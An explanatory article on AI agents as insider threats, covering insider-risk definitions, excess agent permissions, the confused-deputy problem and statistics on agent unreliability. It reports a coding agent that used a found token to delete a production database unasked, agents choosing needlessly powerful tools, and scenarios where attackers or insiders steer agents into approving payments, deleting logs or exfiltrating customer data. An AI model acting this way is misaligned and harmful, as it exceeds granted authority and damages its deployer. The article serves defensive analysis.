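# AI agents as insider threats in enterprise workflows and supply chains

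## What insider risk and AI agents are

Insider risk is the chance that a person or program with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises uses that access in a way that harms the organisation, deliberately or not. The idea developed around human staff, such as a clerk who sells customer records or an engineer who deletes the wrong database. Companies have begun to give similar access to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. An agent needs credentials from its deployer, the organisation that puts it to work. These are the passwords, keys, tokens or open sessions that show a system that a request is authorised. If the agent makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it, the harm comes through access that the deployer granted, so defences against break-ins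 do little to stop it.

### Access and harm, with or without intent

The US government adopted its own definition in the 2012 *National Insider Threat Policy*. The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), which developed the policy for federal agencies, says the president signed it on 21 November. The policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and the threat as the risk that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. Its examples begin with espionage and terrorism and end with the "loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities", which covers a botched deletion as well as sabotage. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out a drawback of this breadth in *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*. A single heading now covered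 both spies and people who leak to the press, so agencies could use their counterintelligence staff against both.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives a wider definition, meant for companies as well, in *Defining Insider Threats*. It defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources", including vendors, custodians and repair staff. The harm may come from malicious, complacent or unintentional acts. In one of CISA's examples of an accident, an employee mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

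By 2017, CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had coded more than 1,600 insider incidents from court documents, interviews and press reports. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), it defines insider threat as the potential for an individual who has or had authorised access to an organisation's assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that "could negatively affect the organization". Under this definition, an act can qualify before it causes any damage.

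CERT and CISA include people whose access has ended, while the federal policy covers only people who still have it. Only CISA treats knowledge of an organisation as equivalent to access. Despite these differences, the three texts agree on the main point. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces them to two elements that do not include bad intent: authorised access, and actions that can do damage.

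Britain later came to define insiders by their access too. Until May 2023, NPSA, the country's authority on protective security, defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access or intends to. It dropped that wording because its research showed that people who meant no harm were also causing losses, and because most definitions in the literature were based on access. It also separated terms that people had used interchangeably. NPSA now defines an insider as anyone with access or knowledge, an insider threat as an insider who intends or is likely to cause harm, and insider risk as the likelihood of harm together with its impact. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), a set of CERT slides, likewise treats risk as the impact and likelihood of a threat. Under NPSA's definitions, a perfectly honest payroll manager still carries insider risk because she has access to the payroll.

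All of these definitions speak of a "person" or an "individual", which leaves open whether software with the same access belongs under the term.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

Security writers usually sort human insiders into three kinds. A malicious insider misuses their access for gain or to settle a grievance. A careless insider ignores the rules or makes mistakes; CISA distinguishes negligence, such as letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, from accidents. An outsider acts through a compromised insider by deceiving them or stealing their login.

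TechTarget, in *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, divides insider risk into 27 percent malicious, 53 percent negligent or mistaken, and 20 percent compromised or manipulated. The figures come from the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents.

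Readers have taken the split in two ways. Ponemon presents the percentages as shares of incidents, whereas Infosecurity Magazine, in *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, treats them as shares of cost. Ponemon's averages per organisation allow a rough check:

| Kind of incident | Published share | Average incidents a year | Share of incidents | Average annual cost | Share of cost |
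|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or error | 53% | 13.8 | 54% | $10.3m | 53% |
| Malicious | 27% | 6.3 | 25% | $4.7m | 24% |
| Credential theft | 20% | 5.3 | 21% | $4.5m | 23% |

Neither calculation reproduces the published split exactly, but incidents come closer overall, and on either reading carelessness accounts for about half.

Every organisation in the study had suffered at least one material insider event, so the figures show how incidents divide among causes, not how often they occur in companies generally. The figures also cover only incidents that someone discovered. Ponemon considers malicious insiders harder to detect than external attackers, so the true malicious share may be higher.

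The 20 percent needs the most care because sources label it differently. Ponemon calls it credential theft and includes outsiders who log in with a stolen password. DTEX, in *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), uses the label "outsmarted employees". TechTarget combines the category with carelessness and calls nearly three-quarters of incidents non-malicious, even though the thieves in these cases act maliciously.

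These labels cover two different events. In one, someone deceives the insider into performing the harmful act. TechTarget reports, for example, that an employee of the engineering group Arup transferred $25 million to someone posing as the chief financial officer. In the other, the insider does nothing and an outsider acts in the insider's name. Agents are vulnerable to both. An outsider can plant text that an agent reads and follows, or steal the agent's token and use it directly. Replacing the token locks out the thief but doesn't make the agent any harder to mislead.

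### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes an agent as an AI model connected to tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, with privileges to act. Five parts of an agent matter most for insider risk.

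The model is usually a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to take in text and produce more. The deployer writes standing instructions that describe the job and its limits. Memory holds notes from earlier work, which the surrounding program feeds back to the model when they seem relevant. Tools are functions that the program can run in response to the model's output, such as "search the supplier database" or "send an email", each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Some tools reach outside services through a connector, a component often supplied by a third party. Credentials give the tools access to the systems they use. In a careful design, the surrounding program holds the credentials and the model never receives the passwords as text.

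An agent's authority is everything it can do with the credentials and tools it can access, including actions its task doesn't require.

### A purchasing agent at work

A hypothetical manufacturer runs an agent in its purchasing department. The agent reads email from suppliers, edits supplier records (including the bank account used to pay each supplier), places orders, and releases about 20 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, so it can move up to about $100,000 an hour.

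The planners have set the agent the goal of keeping three weeks' supply of a bearing, and the stock system shows that the factory has eight days' supply. The surrounding program assembles one long text from the instructions, the goal, the stock report, a note from memory that the last delivery took six days, and the descriptions of the available tools. It passes this text to the model, which outputs a short structured request naming the supplier-search tool and the part number. Nothing has happened outside the program yet. The program then checks that the request has the right form, attaches the credential for the supplier database, runs the search, and adds the results to the text.

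Then the model runs again on the longer text. This time it requests recent email from two approved suppliers, one of which has written that its factory will close for two weeks. On the next run, the model's output names the ordering tool, the other supplier, a quantity and a price. The purchasing system checks the credential, finds that its holder may place orders, and accepts the order. The cycle ends when the model produces a closing report instead of another tool request, or when the program reaches its step limit.

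When the bearings arrive with an invoice for $4,600, a second run of the same kind leads to a payment. The payment system checks that the credential is valid and the amount is below $5,000. It cannot detect whether a genuine invoice or a forged email prompted the request. The agent also had permission to change a supplier's bank account throughout, although neither the order nor the payment required it.

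The agencies' guidance includes a similar scenario, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. The guidance advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the manufacturer should not have let its agent make payments.

A fixed script could do part of this job. An engineer might write a rule that orders 2,000 bearings from the usual supplier whenever stock falls below 400. Another engineer can read the rule and list everything it will ever do, because a new stock figure can trigger an order but can't add a step to the program. But the script can't use the email about the factory closure, so it would still order from the closed factory. Much of the agent's appeal is that it can act on a message nobody planned for, but this also means nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might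 take.

A chatbot might summarise the same emails, make the same mistakes and recommend the second supplier, but a buyer would still have to place the order. The agencies make roughly the same distinction, describing generative AI as making content for people to use or act on, and an agent as connecting to software and acting. The same model can serve in either role. A chatbot becomes an agent once a company connects it to the ordering system and lets it place orders.

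### How widely companies use agents

The most recent large survey on agents is by the consultancy McKinsey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries.

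Use of agents within any one business function is much lower. IDM reports 12 percent for IT, 11 percent for knowledge management, 10 percent for software engineering and a low of 3 percent for manufacturing. Chatbots are much more widely used than agents. In *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, ITPro quotes McKinsey figures of 47 percent for chatbots across the enterprise and about 20 percent for agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and these figures are based on respondents' own accounts of their employers.

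The vendor DTEX reports a similar level, with 19 percent of the organisations in the Ponemon study having put AI agents into daily workflows. The study's interviews ended in September 2025. DTEX lists the figure among its findings on AI for defence, so it may be a poor measure of agent use in purchasing or sales.

Official American statistics use better samples but cover all kinds of AI, not just agents. In the nationally representative survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In McKinsey's survey, a higher share of smaller organisations, 22 percent, were scaling agents alone. But McKinsey counts any organisation with revenue up to $1 billion as smaller, and its respondents probably lean towards companies already interested in AI, so its percentages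 don't represent typical firms well.

Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on whether a survey counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the 18 percent with an employment-weighted estimate of 78 percent from another survey. Weighting can explain only part of the gap between 18 and 78 percent, since the 32 percent figure is also employment-weighted, so the surveys must also differ in whom they reach or what they ask.

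Between 20 and 23 percent of businesses in the Census survey expected to be using AI within six months. Such forecasts have recently been close. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which just over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent then reported using it. In 2023, businesses had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. These forecasts cover AI in general, not agents specifically. The adoption figures for agents don't distinguish a company whose agent sorts helpdesk tickets from one whose agent pays invoices, so they can't show how many agents are able to move money.

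## How agents come to hold more access than their tasks need

The manufacturer's purchasing agent could change a supplier's bank details, though its job was only to order and pay for parts. Perhaps an engineer let it edit supplier records so that it could correct delivery addresses, and those records also contained the bank details. Companies easily end up in this position because they don't distinguish between what they intend an agent to do, what its permissions allow, and what it can reach.

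### Intention, permission and reach

The deployer's intention is partly written in the agent's instructions and partly known only to the people who wrote them. Permissions are the rules that each connected system enforces. A supplier database, for example, checks whether the agent's credential allows editing, but does not record why the company issued that credential. The agent's reach is broader than its permissions because it includes anything the agent can do with the keys, open sessions and other programs it finds while working. If an employee has left the payroll password in a folder that the agent searches for invoices, the agent can get into the payroll system even though nobody gave it permission.

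*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, and counts any credential within an agent's reach towards its "effective authority". In a mailing-list discussion of the same terms, Karp (2026) gives the example of a user who has permission to call a service that updates a database in response. The user has the authority to make that update, even without permission to open the database.

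In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete anything. It found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion request, which Railway's system carried out because the token was valid. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder of PocketOS says he created the token only to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could also delete databases. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The deletion took nine seconds, according to heise online, and Railway later recovered the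 data.

How much of an agent's access is excessive depends on the task. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with an older type of access token. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools in that project. A narrower token would be enough for this, but the user might next ask it to fix a bug, which requires permission to change code. *SkillScope* (2026) makes a similar point about skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. When a user asks only for a report, it is excessive to also collect details of the user's computer and send them out with it, but the same actions are legitimate if the user requested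 them.

Least privilege, a long-standing rule in security engineering, means that each user or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Companies rarely applied this rule to their staff task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they gave access by role instead because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every new assignment. Ordinary software also tends to have excess permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1 percent of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

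Excess access existed before agents, but a clerk or a fixed script leaves most spare permissions unused, whereas an agent may try them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done, and did so more often after a tool temporarily failed. Parkinson and colleagues report that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose the more powerful tool unnecessarily more than 30 percent of the time. The researchers built those scenarios to offer the choice, so the percentages don't show how often agents do this at work.

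### The confused deputy

Someone who lacks access can also make use of an agent's spare access. A program with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A customer could tell the compiler which file to save debugging notes in. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including Tymshare's billing records.

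One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging notes there. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence rather than the customer's rights. The licence covered the directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy has trouble identifying the faulty part. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever staff added another. It could refuse to save notes anywhere in the directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to save them there. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and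 some from the licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a particular file.

Tymshare added a command for choosing between two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. Under that design, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

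The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, issued with five other agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent responds by changing contracts and approving payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the logs record these actions as a trusted agent's usual work.

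Here the agent is the compiler, its access to the financial systems is the licence, and the attacker's requests are the file name. The agent is a confused deputy only if the attacker works through it, so a thief who logs in with the agent's stolen credential isn't using one.

Agents are harder to protect than the Tymshare compiler was. With enough patience, a programmer could have examined every place in the code where the compiler wrote a file. An agent can take direction from any text that reaches its model, including emails, invoices and the output of its tools, so an engineer can't list every place to check.

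### How excess access builds up

The most detailed figures on agents' access come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Respondents could name more than one way their organisations identify agents. Only 36 percent said that agents had dedicated identities, while 43 percent named shared service accounts and 31 percent named employees' accounts.

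Running an agent under an employee's account is quick to set up because the account already works, but it gives the agent access meant for a whole job rather than one task. If a sales manager uses such an agent to schedule meetings, it may also be able to open the customer database, several shared drives and years of email. Some products are designed to work this way. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that runs on an employee's computer, reads the employee's files and browses the web with their logged-in cookies, which keep a browser signed in to a site.

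A service account belongs to software rather than to a person. When several programs share one, the account must have every permission that any of them needs, and each program gets them all. If the purchasing agent shares an account with the program that closes old supplier records, it can close supplier records too. Sharing also makes it harder to cut off an agent's access. Inc. Russia describes a VentureBeat poll of 102 specialists in which 60 percent of organisations that gave each agent its own identity could withdraw its access within minutes, against 33 percent of those with shared credentials. The poll is small, and organisations with separate identities may be faster simply because they are better run.

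Agents also hold excess access because their credentials and permissions stay in force too long. The PocketOS token was still valid long after anyone was thinking about what it could do. In Baron's survey, 9 percent of respondents said their organisations rarely or never replaced agents' credentials, and 33 percent didn't know how often they did. Permissions can also become outdated if a system checks them only when an agent starts up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that keeps relying on approvals from start-up after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check for each request.

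Agents also gain authority through other agents. Suppose the manufacturer has a second agent that releases large payments for any invoice the purchasing agent has marked as approved. The purchasing agent still has permission to pay only $5,000 at a time. But by Karp's distinction, it now also has authority over large payments, which a list of its own permissions wouldn't show.

Some agents never go through an approval process. An employee may install one on a work computer and sign it in to company systems without anyone responsible for security deciding what it should do or be able to reach. In a survey the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April 2026, 82 percent of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments, and 65 percent of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. Five days earlier, it had published *More Than Half of Organizations Experience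 AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for AI. In that survey, 47 percent had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53 percent had had agents exceed their intended permissions. The 18-point gap between the two incident rates suggests that the result depends heavily on the question and on who answers it.

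Often nobody is responsible for removing an agent's excess access. Baron found that security teams were responsible for agents' access in 28 percent of organisations, developers in 21 percent and IT in 19 percent, while 9 percent had no clear owner. Setting up proper credentials for one agent took at least a day in half of the organisations, and more than ten days in 7 percent. Baron suggests that shared accounts and long-lived credentials become practical shortcuts. Agents with narrow access also interrupt people to ask for more. One vendor cited by Parkinson and colleagues reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts, though that figure doesn't show how many deserved approval.

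### What the Cloud Security Alliance survey measured

In Baron's survey, 68 percent of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, and 74 percent think agents often receive more access than they need. Both results have circulated widely.

The first figure, 68 percent, is weaker than it sounds because it counts everyone who could not distinguish the two "very clearly", including people who could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. The second figure, 74 percent, combines the 53 percent who somewhat agreed with the 21 percent who strongly agreed. It records opinions about agents in general, and the survey did not compare agents' permissions with their tasks. A more concrete question asked how often agents inherit access that was meant for a person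 or another system. Of the respondents, 19 percent answered often, 33 percent sometimes, and 29 percent rarely or never.

Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, had an interest in the outcome because it sells software for managing agents' access. The alliance collected the responses online in January 2026, and its description of the method omits the response rate and how it found the respondents. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, the 68 percent figure would have a margin of error of about six points.

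The sample also leans towards companies that already use agents. Two-thirds of respondents reported using agents that automate tasks, far more than in McKinsey's larger survey. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for the survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), states that 85 percent of organisations use agents in production. But 18 percent of respondents said they used none, so the true share can't be above 82 percent. The survey is decent evidence that borrowed and shared identities are common among companies with agents, but it is a poor guide to how much excess access those agents have.

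### When an employee uses an agent to steal

Suppose a salesman who is about to join a competitor tells an agent on his computer to gather the company's customer list and send it to him privately. He is allowed to read the list, and the agent uses his account. The theft is his act because he chose the goal and knew it was wrong. He would have been a malicious insider if he had copied the list by hand. The agent is his tool, as a photocopier might have been in an earlier theft, though it can also work out steps that he wouldn't know how to take.

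The insider-risk vendor DTEX simulated this kind of theft in June 2026. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes a 24-minute test in which researchers had Anthropic's desktop agent put customer information into a draft email, and a 10-minute test in which they had it bundle and transfer files. The agent used the employee's existing sessions, so it didn't have to log in, which DTEX says is often the biggest hurdle for automation. The researchers exploited no software flaw, according to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*.

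The two tests show that the theft is possible, but they don't measure how often it occurs. DTEX also didn't time a person doing the same work by hand, and a person might paste a customer summary into an email in less than 24 minutes. DTEX's argument that agents lower the skill needed for theft is plausible, but neither test measured whether they do.

The case is less simple when the employee lacks the necessary access. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete those logs, but the agent has permission and deletes them. The insider still intended the harm, but this time the agent is a confused deputy, and the deployer made the harm possible by giving it write access across the file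 system. Even if the insider were dismissed, another could exploit the same access.

At PocketOS, by contrast, no person wanted the database deleted. The agent itself chose the steps that deleted it, so there was no culprit to remove and no malicious instruction to block. DTEX makes a similar distinction, profiling an insider's motives only where a human contributes intent or control and relying on technical signals where an agent acts alone.

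When an agent works through an employee's account, its actions appear under the employee's name, so an investigator may struggle to tell what caused a transfer. According to CyberScoop, a company that keeps no record of the agent's instructions may be unable to establish whether the employee ordered the transfer, the agent made a mistake, or someone else's text misled it. In DTEX's simulations, the researchers gave the instructions from a phone, and DTEX's monitoring software on the computer could not detect them.

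## Why agents make unpredictable and damaging errors

An agent can damage its deployer's systems even when nobody has misled it and no employee is using it to steal. In these cases it resembles the careless employees whose errors make up about half of recorded insider incidents. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a policy submission, describes agents as a risk "even without adversaries". An agent's errors are harder to work around than a clerk's consistent mistakes, because the same request may result in a correct payment one day and a wrong one the next.

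### What unpredictability means

An agent is unpredictable when its deployer can't tell beforehand what a request will lead to. It may respond to the same request with different actions. It may fail after a small change, such as a rephrased instruction or a new date format. Or its failures may range from a misspelt name to a deleted database, with no way to tell how severe the next one will be.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts measures of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. It defines consistency as repeatable behaviour, robustness as stability under small changes, and safety as a limit on the harm from failures. It uses "predictability" more narrowly than this section does, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.

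An agent's consistency is separate from its average success rate. To score consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 60 percent. A steady agent always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, so it scores 1. An erratic agent succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so it scores 0.04. The deployer can't safely leave any task to the erratic agent, but it can use the steady one and give the 40 tasks that agent fails to a clerk.

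Repeated runs also help to separate accidents from malice. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias squared plus variance, where bias is a tendency towards one wrong answer and variance is the scatter among answers. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show bias, while failures that come mostly from variance resemble industrial accidents. An employee who diverts payments sends them to his own account every time, so an agent that pays a different wrong supplier on each run probably has no such aim. Consistent errors don't prove malice, though, since an agent might simply misread European dates every time.

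### How small differences grow

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the program around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, when the program always takes the most probable piece, the same request often produces different outputs. This happens because servers process many requests together and add up numbers in an order that depends on how busy they are. The order affects the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied pieces is most probable.

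An agent adds each output to the text the model reads next, so an early difference affects everything after it. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and produced different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable.

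Agents also behave less consistently when a request is vague. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the agents scored 0.87 for calling the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. The score for inputs was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clear ones. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60 percent of the time.

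Yagubyan found that variation in the order of an agent's tool calls predicted failure, while variation in the inputs to those calls did not, and concluded that differences in inputs are harmless. Many of them were, since a contact search returns the same person for "Alice" and "alice". But the study used simulated tools, mild tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, and its finding is a poor guide to agents that handle money. When the purchasing agent calls the payment tool, the inputs are the amount and the supplier, so a different input could mean paying the wrong amount or the wrong company.

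### The arithmetic of repeated work

Even a fairly reliable agent will fail if it does enough work. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The same formula applies to whole tasks, so an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts will succeed eight times in a row about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸).

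When a harm is rare but serious, the useful figure is the chance that it happens at least once. An agent that takes a harmful action in one task out of 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance of taking at least one over 10,000 tasks (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). At 20 payments an hour, the manufacturer's purchasing agent would make 10,000 payments in 500 hours.

All of these results assume that every step or task is equally hard and that the outcome of one does not affect the chance of success on the next. The 50-step calculation also assumes that the agent never notices and repairs a mistake.

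Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) extended the same reasoning to agents in general. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need to do the work. The agent therefore has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Under this model, the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time would be about a third as long. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can handle, had found a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80 percent tasks were a sixth to a quarter as long.

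Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve can't establish this either. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the easy ones raise the success rate among long tasks, and the risk appears to decline even if it is constant within each task.

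Agents' failures cluster on particular tasks instead of occurring independently across runs. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which all runs of a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, against about 60 percent predicted under independence. In Ord's model, the task length at which an agent succeeds in all four runs half the time is a quarter of the length at which it succeeds in one run half the time. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 in METR's data. This clustering is better for a deployer than independent failures would be. An agent with an average success rate of 90 percent could have anything from a 43 percent to a 90 percent chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight. It would reach the higher figure if it always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth.

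Bunched errors become dangerous when many copies of one model work side by side. Suppose a company has 100 purchasing agents that share a model, and each makes 100 payments. If each payment independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the company should expect one harmful payment on average and has a 63 percent chance of at least one. Now suppose all harmful payments come from a shared flaw, such as misreading a new invoice layout that reaches every copy at the same time. If each round of 100 payments, one per agent, has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the flaw, the average is the same. The company then has only about a 1 percent chance of any harmful payment, but if the flaw is triggered, all 100 agents make one, at a total cost of up to $500,000.

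Buying models from several companies only partly solves this. On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a system is. Answering test questions is quite different from acting in a payment system, but a deployer who uses one model to check another should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

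### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of older and newer models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which required web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In other runs, they rephrased the instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail at random.

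Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved somewhat on the airline tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the group's online scoreboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The narrower range for reliability proves little because the two scales measure different things.

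The tracker's score for outcome consistency is more informative, and the best models do somewhat better on it. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the other eleven between 0.55 and 0.80. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. The group corrected this measure after outside readers found a mistake in it. The earlier version gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so older copies of the results make agents look more erratic than they were.

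More accurate agents are not much better at recognising their own failures. One of the group's measures is how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed successfully than about one it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the tracker's most accurate agent scores 0.54, so a deployer couldn't rely on that agent to pass its doubtful cases to a person. Agents generally coped well when tools failed, but some were still sensitive to how a request was phrased. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

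Several other studies compared what an agent can do with what it does every time. Bjarnason and colleagues used open models in their coding experiments. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated 32 coding scenarios with GLM-5.1, which its researchers chose as a mid-range model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on database tasks.

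| Study | Model | Tasks | Runs compared | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 500 coding | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 500 coding | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 107 planning | 3 | 43.9% | 13.1% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 coding | 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% |
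| *Autonomous Data Processing* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 database | 3 | 72.0% | 65.0% |

The rows show that one successful demonstration by an agent can mean very different things, but they aren't a ranking, because the tasks and the number of runs differ. An average score can also hide inconsistency between runs. GLM-5.1's overall score hardly moved from one run to the next, yet half of the 32 scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. In one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

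Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence for improvement. It had the same outcome in all three runs on 93 percent of 100 tasks, compared with 78 to 79 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2. However, it failed all three runs on 28 of those 93 tasks.

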